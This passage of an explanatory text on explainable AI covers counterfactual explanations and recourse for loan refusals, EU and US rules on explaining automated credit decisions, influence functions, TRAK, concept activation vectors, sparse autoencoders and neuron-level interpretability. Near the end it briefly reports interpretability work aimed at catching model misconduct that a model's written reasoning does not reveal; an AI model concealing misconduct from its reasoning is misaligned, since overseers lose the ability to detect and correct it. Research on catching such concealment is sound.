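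| Scaling | Distance to an income of 40 | Distance to one missed payment | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, income in thousands | 10 | 1 | Missed payment |
| None, income in hundreds of thousands | 0.1 | 1 | Income |
| MAD of 20 for income, 1 for missed payments | 0.5 | 1 | Income |
| MAD of 5 for income, 1 for missed payments | 2 | 1 | Missed payment |

The first two rows differ only in the unit of income, which is a good reason to scale. But scaling by the MAD makes the explanation depend on the other customers. A bank whose customers have similar incomes (the last row) would explain the same refusal differently from a bank whose customers' incomes vary a lot. The MAD can also be zero. If most customers have never missed a payment, the median number of missed payments is zero and so is the median distance from it, so someone has to choose another scale by hand.

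The algorithm also needs a final check, because the search approaches the threshold without reaching it. With a MAD of 20 for income and 1 for missed payments, the best x′ for λ above 1 raises income by 10 − 10/λ. At λ = 10 that gives an income of 39 and a score of 0.95, and at λ = 100 an income of 39.9 and a score of 0.995. The bank would refuse both. The program should therefore move x′ slightly further and query the actual decision before showing it to the applicant.

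### Few, realistic, actionable and several

Later researchers added requirements that the original formula does not guarantee:

- Few changes. An applicant can act on one or two changes but hardly on forty small ones. Adding up absolute differences helps, because it favours putting the whole change into one feature. With squared differences and the scaling from the third row of the table, the closest point would be an income of 38 and 1.8 missed payments.
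- Realistic inputs. Nobody has missed 1.8 payments. Restricting the search to whole numbers fixes that, but the result can still be off-distribution, like the 19-year-old with thirty years in work.
- Actionable changes. Advice to be three years younger is useless to a job applicant, so the search has to hold some features fixed.
- Several alternatives. One person can find a better-paid job and another can more easily pay off a debt. Some programs therefore search for a set of counterfactuals that differ from one another.

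In the loan example, an actionable counterfactual has to change income, however the features are scaled, because the applicant cannot undo a past missed payment. If the bank counts only the last two years, however, the applicant can also wait for an old missed payment to drop out of the record.

Counterfactuals are easier to check than attributions, because anyone who can query the model can verify one with a single query. However, that query cannot rule out a closer counterfactual. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), most programs search heuristically and return a close input, not necessarily the closest. For example, an applicant might be told, correctly, that they would have got the loan with an income of 45,000, when 40,000 would have been enough.

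A counterfactual explanation is exactly defined once the user has fixed the distance measure, the desired output and the features that may change. Some programs find one using only queries to the model, and others use gradients. Less is known about whether these explanations benefit real applicants. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite psychological research in which children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently. That suggests adults will understand a counterfactual explanation, but it does not show that the explanation helps them.

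### When following the advice fails

Recourse means steps a person can take to get a different decision from the model. A true counterfactual can still be poor recourse.

A counterfactual explanation describes the model as it was on the day of the refusal. If the applicant takes a year to reach an income of 40 and the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold from 1 to 1.1, the bank will refuse again, because the applicant now needs 42. Aiming well past the threshold gives some protection, but it makes the advice harder to follow.

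Changing one feature can also change others, but the search treats each feature as if it could change alone. Suppose the bank also adds 0.05 points for every thousand in savings, and an applicant with no savings would save half of any extra income. Each extra thousand earned then adds 0.075 points instead of 0.05, so the applicant needs a raise of only about 6.7 thousand, not the 10 thousand given by the counterfactual. The counterfactual can also understate the raise needed. If the model rewards years in the same job, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more loses points for tenure. Huang and Grote describe a remedy by Karimi and colleagues, which searches for the action that takes the least effort and uses a causal model to predict everything the action will change. This is the right calculation but, like causal Shapley values, it needs causal knowledge that few lenders have.

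The third problem is that a feature may predict repayment without affecting it. Suppose people who apply from a desktop computer repay slightly more often, and the model gives them points for it. An applicant who borrows a computer gets a higher score but is no more likely to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues think recourse should change both the decision and the true outcome, so that the bank approves the loan and the applicant repays it. Advice that changes only the decision also tends to stop working, because once enough people follow it, the feature no longer predicts repayment and the bank has a reason to update the model. Huang and Grote add that well-off people are better placed to exploit such advice.

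### What the law requires

Four legal rules bear on a loan refusal in the EU or the United States. They differ in when they apply as well as in what they require:

| Rule | When it applies | What the applicant can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
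| Directive (EU) 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to give their own view, and a review |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, where the person sees an adverse effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
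| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusals of credit and other adverse actions | The specific principal reasons |

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the GDPR provision on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight, and argued that it could withhold further details as trade secrets.

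The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The duty to explain applies even when the system is complex.

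The word "actually" matters for post-hoc methods because a plausible explanation may not match the real scoring. CK received such an explanation. The Court set no technical test of faithfulness, but a lender that sends customers explanations from a loosely fitting surrogate model would have trouble arguing that they describe what it actually applied.

In a remark that favours counterfactuals, the Court also said that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her the extent to which a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. The remark permits such an explanation but does not require it, and the Court did not mention the closest change or changes she could make. In the loan example, "an income of 40, or one missed payment fewer" fits the remark well, but it would not reveal whether the model also used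 the applicant's address. A careful lender would therefore list the data used and add the counterfactuals.

A company that relies on trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access in such cases.

Article 15(1)(h) applies only to solely automated decisions, but the CJEU reads this category broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, it held that a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by having a clerk pass on the score.

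The consumer credit directive (Directive 2023/2225) avoids the difficulty because it covers any assessment that "involves" automated processing. In the Council of the EU's text, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Article 18(9) requires a lender that rejects an application to tell the consumer, where applicable, that the assessment was automated and how to contest it.

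Member states had to adopt these rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). On 1 October 2026, the European Commission gave 16 late member states, including Portugal, two months to put the directive into national law, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). Spain had still not passed its reform by 20 November, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). A directive normally binds private lenders only through national law, so applicants in these countries may have to rely on the GDPR for now.

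Article 86 of the AI Act covers creditworthiness scoring, which the Act classifies as high-risk, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Anyone relying on Article 86 will need to check the dates in the current consolidated text.

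American law requires creditors to give reasons for refusing credit, rather than explain the logic behind the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not specific enough. This duty comes from a statute and a binding regulation, so an agency could not end it by withdrawing guidance about AI.

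The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These are two baselines, and they can give different answers. In the loan example, the applicant gets 1.5 points for income and −1 for missed payments. With invented averages, the shortfalls might be:

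| Comparison group | Average income | Average missed payments | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 32 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All applicants | 50 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The main reason is missed payments in the first row and income in the second. With only two features, the bank would probably list both. With fifty features and room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine whether the applicant is told about a particular feature. Unlike a counterfactual, neither version shows how much income would have been enough.

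### Errors somewhere nearby

Recourse means working out what to do next on the assumption that the refusal was correct, whereas a person who contests a decision thinks it was wrong. The CJEU says the main purpose of the right to an explanation of an automated decision is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations help very little with that.

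They first distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. It is "normatively" contestable if the applicant would in fact have repaid the loan. It is "epistemically" contestable if the applicant's features warranted approval, meaning that p(x), the true probability of repayment for people with those features, is above the bank's threshold τ. The bank has only a model's estimate of p and a record of the applicant's features, which may contain mistakes, and it doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid.

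An explanation describes the estimate and does not contain p either. To find an error, the applicant has to compare the explanation with an intuition about how such decisions ought to go. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such comparisons, and assume in the applicant's favour that the intuition is correct:

- A counterfactual can clash with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. If the bank refuses an income of 39.9 and approves one of 40, one of the two decisions must be wrong. It may be the approval.
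- LIME can clash with the intuition that a feature should push in one direction. Suppose it gives income a negative weight. If the linear fit is good enough, the model's estimate must be wrong somewhere in the neighbourhood. "Good enough" means that the mean squared error is smaller than the variance of income's own term in the fit. But the error may be too small to change anyone's decision.
- An anchor can clash with the intuition that certain facts are sufficient for approval. Suppose an anchor predicts refusal with a precision of 0.95, and 10% of the altered inputs satisfy both the anchor and the facts that should guarantee approval. The model can approve at most 5% of the altered inputs within the anchor, so it wrongly refuses some of that 10%. The applicant need not be among them.

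In each case, the applicant learns that the model makes an error on some input close to their own. Most models make some errors, so this is little reason to overturn a particular refusal.

The proofs are sound on their assumptions, but some of the assumptions are generous. Any approval threshold gives different decisions to some people who are almost identical, so the intuition behind the first comparison cannot hold everywhere unless the bank approves everyone or no one. The LIME result assumes that the altered inputs stay close to the applicant and have independent features. LIME's default sampling for tables covers most of the data, so the error cannot even be said to lie near the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to be insufficient too, but their proofs cover only these three.

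### Evidence about the decision itself

They propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to overturn a decision.

The first is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally good models trained by the same process disagree about the applicant. If 70% of them refuse and 30% approve, one group must be wrong, so a randomly drawn model has at least a 30% chance of deciding wrongly. This is a fair criticism of how the bank reached its decision, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, because the 30% minimum applies to the random draw and the models that refuse may well be right.

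The second is an incorrect feature value. Suppose one of the two missed payments in the bank's record belongs to a different customer with the same name. With the correct record, the applicant scores 1 and the bank's model approves the loan. This argument assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right values, which a bank can hardly dispute while it is using the model. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

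The third is overruling evidence, relevant facts the model never considers. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant might show a signed contract for a better job. They support this with a theorem that ideal decisions based on more features produce no more errors on average than ideal decisions based on fewer.

The theorem counts every error equally, so it holds for a threshold of 0.5, but for other thresholds errors have to be weighted by their cost. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above 0.8, and it knows only that each applicant's probability is 0.85. It approves everyone, and 15% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the applicants into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75. The bank now refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, and the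 share of wrong decisions rises to 40%. But a threshold of 0.8 implies that a default costs four times as much as a wrongly refused loan, and with those weights the new evidence reduces the average cost from 0.60 to 0.475. The principle therefore still holds, but the benefit goes to the bank on average and not necessarily to the applicants.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may already have rights to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR. The case is strongest for incorrect values, because the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the right of access lets people check that their data are correct. The right to express a point of view gives some support for a right to overruling evidence. For predictive multiplicity, they rely on a recital about appropriate statistical procedures, which is weak support for requiring a company to train dozens of alternative models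 when a customer applies for a phone contract.

### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote are more favourable to counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. A nearby error might meet that standard, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

A discrimination claim such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" concerns the decision itself, and the applicant does not have to show that anyone's probability was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so their proofs don't apply to this use of counterfactuals. Huang and Grote argue that an applicant may rely on such a counterfactual even if a different change, such as one more year of experience, would have been smaller. This seems right, because the distance measure was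 designed to find convenient advice and does not determine which reasons are legitimate.

This test works only for features that the model receives. Directive 2023/2225 excludes data on race and health, among other sensitive categories, from credit assessments. A compliant model therefore has no race input to change, so the direct counterfactual will not reveal discrimination through postcodes.

Other mistakes are harder to find with counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. This is reasonable for most people because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him challenge the prediction only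 if he knows all this. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it recorded her ratio of debt to income incorrectly. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the mistake, but the bank might send her one about something else. Showing her the record would be simpler and would always expose the mistake.

The choice of counterfactual is a general problem because a refusal has many true ones and the lender usually picks which to give. Counterfactuals about things a person can change are useful for recourse, but a discrimination claim calls for ones about characteristics the person can't change, such as race and age. A lender can send only the first kind without saying anything false or revealing possible discrimination. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants choose several queries themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues want similar access to alternative inputs,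 so the two papers largely agree on the practical remedy.

Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request a review without presenting any evidence. Where that right is in force, a counterfactual that is only good enough to start a review does little to help borrowers, and the harder problem is persuading the reviewer. Such a counterfactual could be more useful for challenging decisions by employers and hospitals, which the directive doesn't cover.

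Letting applicants choose also has limits. Queries have to be capped, because unlimited queries would allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Yet a model may seem fair when sex and race are tested separately and still refuse a black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man. Ruling this out requires testing every combination of features, which takes three tests for two yes/no features and 31 for five. Most applicants would not know which combinations to test first. Huang and Grote suggest giving them case workers who know the law, the field and earlier disputes, but leave open how much of that cost is acceptable.

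## Explanations by training example and by concept

Feature attributions and counterfactuals explain a prediction in terms of the input. Influence functions trace it to the examples the model learned from, so a bank could look up the past borrowers whose records did most to lower an applicant's score. Concept methods relate a prediction to ideas such as "striped" or "sarcastic", which no single pixel or word represents. Influence functions and concept methods both need more access than counterfactuals do.

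### Removing one training example

The obvious way to find out what a training example contributed is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for each of 50,000 examples takes 50,000 training runs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) avoid retraining by using a technique from statistics. They use calculus to work out how the fitted parameters would respond to a tiny reduction in the example's weight in the training loss, then extrapolate to a weight of zero.

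Write θ for the trained parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and n for the number of training examples. Removing z changes the loss on a test case t by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradients here are slopes with respect to the parameters, whereas heatmaps use slopes with respect to the input. ∇L(z, θ) measures how the loss on z changes with the parameters. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe its curvature. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the gradient for z into a change in the parameters, and multiplying by ∇L(t, θ) converts that into a change in the loss on t. A positive result means that the prediction for t would get worse without z.

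The derivation assumes that the parameters exactly minimise the training loss and that this loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The extrapolation also assumes that removing one example doesn't change the model much.

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. For z = 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, so removing that value should change θ by about −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimated change is too small because the method divides by n instead of n − 1. The error is 25% with four values and 0.1% with 1,000.

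Estimates of the loss can be further off. For a test value of 3, the loss is 0.5 whether the mean is 4 or 2, but the formula predicts a change of −1.5, which would make the loss negative. Such errors are unlikely to matter when each example has little effect, but people are often looking for the extreme examples.

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian H has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid building it. They use an iterative method to approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient once, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

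In one example, they trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to explain these errors, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a child. Influence functions did identify the cause. For a misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

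### Do the estimates match retraining?

For logistic regression, Koh and Liang found that influence-function estimates match the actual changes in test loss when a training example is removed and the model is retrained. They also tested a small image network with 2,616 parameters, which violated the method's assumptions. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

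Influence functions do worse on larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the test on handwritten digits in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). For the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the small network but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried. Even for a tiny network whose Hessian they could compute exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) but 0.51 without it.

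Retraining is also an unreliable standard. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model a little longer on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training images.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the mismatch into five parts. Three dominated on every task:

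- Retraining starts from random weights, but the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones.
- Software adds a damping term to H so that it can invert it, which holds the estimate close to the trained weights.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the model even if nobody removes anything.

The straight-line extrapolation and the numerical shortcuts mattered much less. Bae and colleagues therefore think that influence functions answer a different question: how would the trained network change if it had to fit z less well, while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data as close as possible to what they are now? They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and computed it directly for comparison. The table gives the rank correlation of influence estimates with each standard on handwritten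 digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, so correlations below about 0.45 are hard to distinguish from chance. Random examples are also a harder test than the 100 most influential examples, which Koh and Liang used. Basu and colleagues likewise found that the estimates were much better for the top examples than for those with middling scores.

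The reinterpretation is a convincing diagnosis, but how reassuring it is depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer looking for mislabelled examples can use the PBRF just as well as retraining. A novelist who wants to know whether a model would write the same way if it had never seen her book needs the result of retraining, which influence functions don't reliably predict.

### TRAK and the retraining test

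Removing one example at a time produces tiny effects that are easily lost in noise. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test that removes half the data instead:

1. Draw 100 random halves of the training set and train five models on each.
2. For a test case, average the outputs of the five models for each half.
3. Predict the output for each half by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
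4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then average over many test cases.

The linear datamodeling score directly checks what the attributions are supposed to predict, but it requires 500 training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

Their attribution method, TRAK, replaces the network with a problem for which a good formula already exists:

1. Approximate the network near its trained weights by a linear function of the weights, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
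2. Compress each gradient, which may have millions of entries, by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of removing an example from a logistic regression.
4. Repeat with several models trained on random subsets of the data, and average.
5. Set small scores to zero.

For a single model, before the last two steps, the scores for a test case t are

φ(t)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q,

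where φ(t) is the compressed gradient for t, the rows of Φ are the compressed gradients of the training examples, and Q multiplies each example's score by one minus the probability that the model gives its correct label. ΦᵀΦ takes over the role of the Hessian.

TRAK performed about as well on this test as datamodels and needed over 100 times less computation. Datamodels fit the scores to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The linear approximation causes substantial error, but the resulting scores still separate highly influential examples from the rest. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy that separation.

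An explanation averaged over several models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not just the model in use. Park and colleagues note that checkpoints saved during a single training run can replace the extra models.

### Tracing what a language model learned

Researchers have since applied influence functions to large language models, with mixed results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, summarise two studies from 2025. Chang and colleagues found that their method, TrackStar, was worse than BM25, an ordinary keyword search formula, at finding training text that states a given fact. Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. (Tracing an answer to documents supplied in the prompt is a separate task.)

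A low score on such a search doesn't prove that the attribution is wrong. If the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland appears in fifty articles, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so a faithful estimate of its individual effect should be near zero. Permutation importance has the same problem with a feature and its exact copy, because it divides the credit between them and each gets less.

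Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, controlled for such repetition. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only the documents stating a fact could have taught it the answer. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but under 10% when each had fifty. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question brought its recovery rate close to zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' unique names.

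They found that the evidence in a document is usually in a few tokens (words or pieces of words), while standard methods average over the whole text. The usual training loss makes this worse because its gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p = 0.99 for the token that states it, that token counts for a hundredth of what it would without the factor.

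Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using a different loss, and scored each document by its top tokens only. Together, the changes raised one simple method's recall from 0.01 to 1.00 in a test with fifty documents per fact plus distractors. Either change alone raised it to only about a third. Across several methods and datasets, the gains were 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also improved results on an existing benchmark that actually retrains models, which is better evidence than finding the right documents.

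Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the method works for what a model learns in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separated the training text that contains it from the rest. They trained one model on all the text and another without the separated part, to confirm that the model learned the property from that part. Then they checked whether influence scores identified it. The influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the model's size and the approximation used. The study used small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

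Influence scores can help a researcher find training texts worth reading, but they are less reliable for predicting the effect of deleting those texts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to ask a network about ideas that people choose, such as whether stripes matter when it recognises a zebra. Their method goes as follows:

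1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that points from the random side to the concept side is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For an image x of a zebra, compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along v.
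5. Report the share of zebra images for which it rises.

In symbols, the sensitivity in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) is the vector of activations and h is the zebra score as a function of those activations. The final share is the TCAV score (testing with concept activation vectors). A score of 0.9 means that moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the zebra images.

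TCAV needs random controls because a meaningless direction can score as high as a real concept. Suppose the zebra score is 2a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the last layer. If the vector for stripes is (1, 0), the sensitivity is 2 for every image and the TCAV score is 1. The meaningless direction (0.6, 0.8) has a sensitivity of 0.4 for every image, so its TCAV score is also 1, and the opposite direction scores 0. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many sets of random images. They also train vectors to separate random images from other random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from the scores of those vectors.

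If all the striped pictures show animals on grass, the vector may point partly towards grass, and comparing it with random images will not reveal this. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a tiny positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

Within these limits, the method lets experts test how a network responds to concepts they use themselves. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. They found that, for mild cases, the network was sensitive to a sign that doctors associate with more advanced disease. A heatmap would have shown only which parts of the image influenced the grade. But somebody has to think of the concept and collect examples of it, so the method can't discover a concept that nobody suspected.

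### Sparse autoencoders

A simple way to look for concepts without labels is to check which inputs activate each neuron most strongly. Researchers had largely abandoned this method by 2023 because many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a direction that spans several neurons.

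For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each neuron helps represent more than one concept, so neither has a clear meaning alone. But if only one concept is present at a time, the two activations together still identify it.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a second, small network that takes the activations a, turns them into a longer list of numbers c, and rebuilds a from c:

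c = max(0, Wa + b), â = Vc + b′.

Training chooses W, V, b and b′ to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ cⱼ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the numbers in c to zero. Each entry of c is called a feature of the autoencoder. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature. The method therefore needs no labels to find the features, but naming them still requires interpretation, and the user has to choose λ and the length of c.

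The results can look very impressive, with features that seem to stand for particular places or people, but their usefulness is less clear. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used the features to detect properties of text in difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data. The features sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

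Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values:

| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

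These numbers cast at least as much doubt on the tests as on the autoencoders. If random directions score almost as well, a high score can't show that the network uses those features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about untrained networks, for which sparse autoencoders and several other methods can also produce plausible explanations. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

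The features a sparse autoencoder finds may also depend on its training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one autoencoder trained on a hundredth of the usual data scored 0.66 for interpretability, compared with 0.68 for the full version. But according to the paper's subtitle, similar behaviour does not guarantee that the same features will appear again. A feature that disappears when the autoencoder is retrained is weak evidence of what the original network represents.

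### Back to single neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata went further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find some of the early evidence for superposition but now thinks that researchers misread it.

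Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, have a single main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of jobs can be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

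A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic tests. AI agents wrote short descriptions of a model's neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a much better test than asking whether a description sounds right, although random text is an easy comparison.

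*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computing with religion when judged by the texts that activate it, but its output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

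This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron that promotes two unrelated concepts would still pass Anthropic's test if it never promoted both at once.

Readable neurons also don't guarantee a readable prediction. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models and counted the neurons that remained. The smallest model in the Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, and the largest needed about 286,000. That is too many descriptions for a person to read to understand one token, even if every description is correct. The post does not test the 90% estimate, but a test is planned next.

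Neurons are already useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An organisation that has labelled examples should probably train a classifier instead.

### Which family is more mature?

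Training-data attribution has a better-defined target than concept-based explanation. It estimates how a model would change if an example were removed and the model retrained, and with a small model anyone can check the estimate by retraining. The approximations it relies on work for logistic regression but become unreliable in deep networks. Software is improving. Sindlinger and colleagues used an open-source library, Bergson, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes another, built for large language models. Most outsiders still can't use either on a commercial model, because they don't have its training data.

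Concept activation vectors are well defined once the user has fixed the examples, the layer and the class, and the random controls give some protection against false findings. The Captum library, mentioned in the section on heatmaps, includes them. Sparse autoencoders are much less mature. They minimise a precise quantity, but researchers have not agreed on how to check whether the features they find are the network's own, and the argument for using neurons instead is only months old.

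Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on problems such as finding the cause of a model's unwanted behaviour and catching misconduct that the model's written reasoning does not reveal.

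## Explaining what a language model has written

Most users of a commercial language model can see the prompt but not the model's training data or neurons. They can look for the parts of the prompt that led to an answer, or ask the model to explain the answer.

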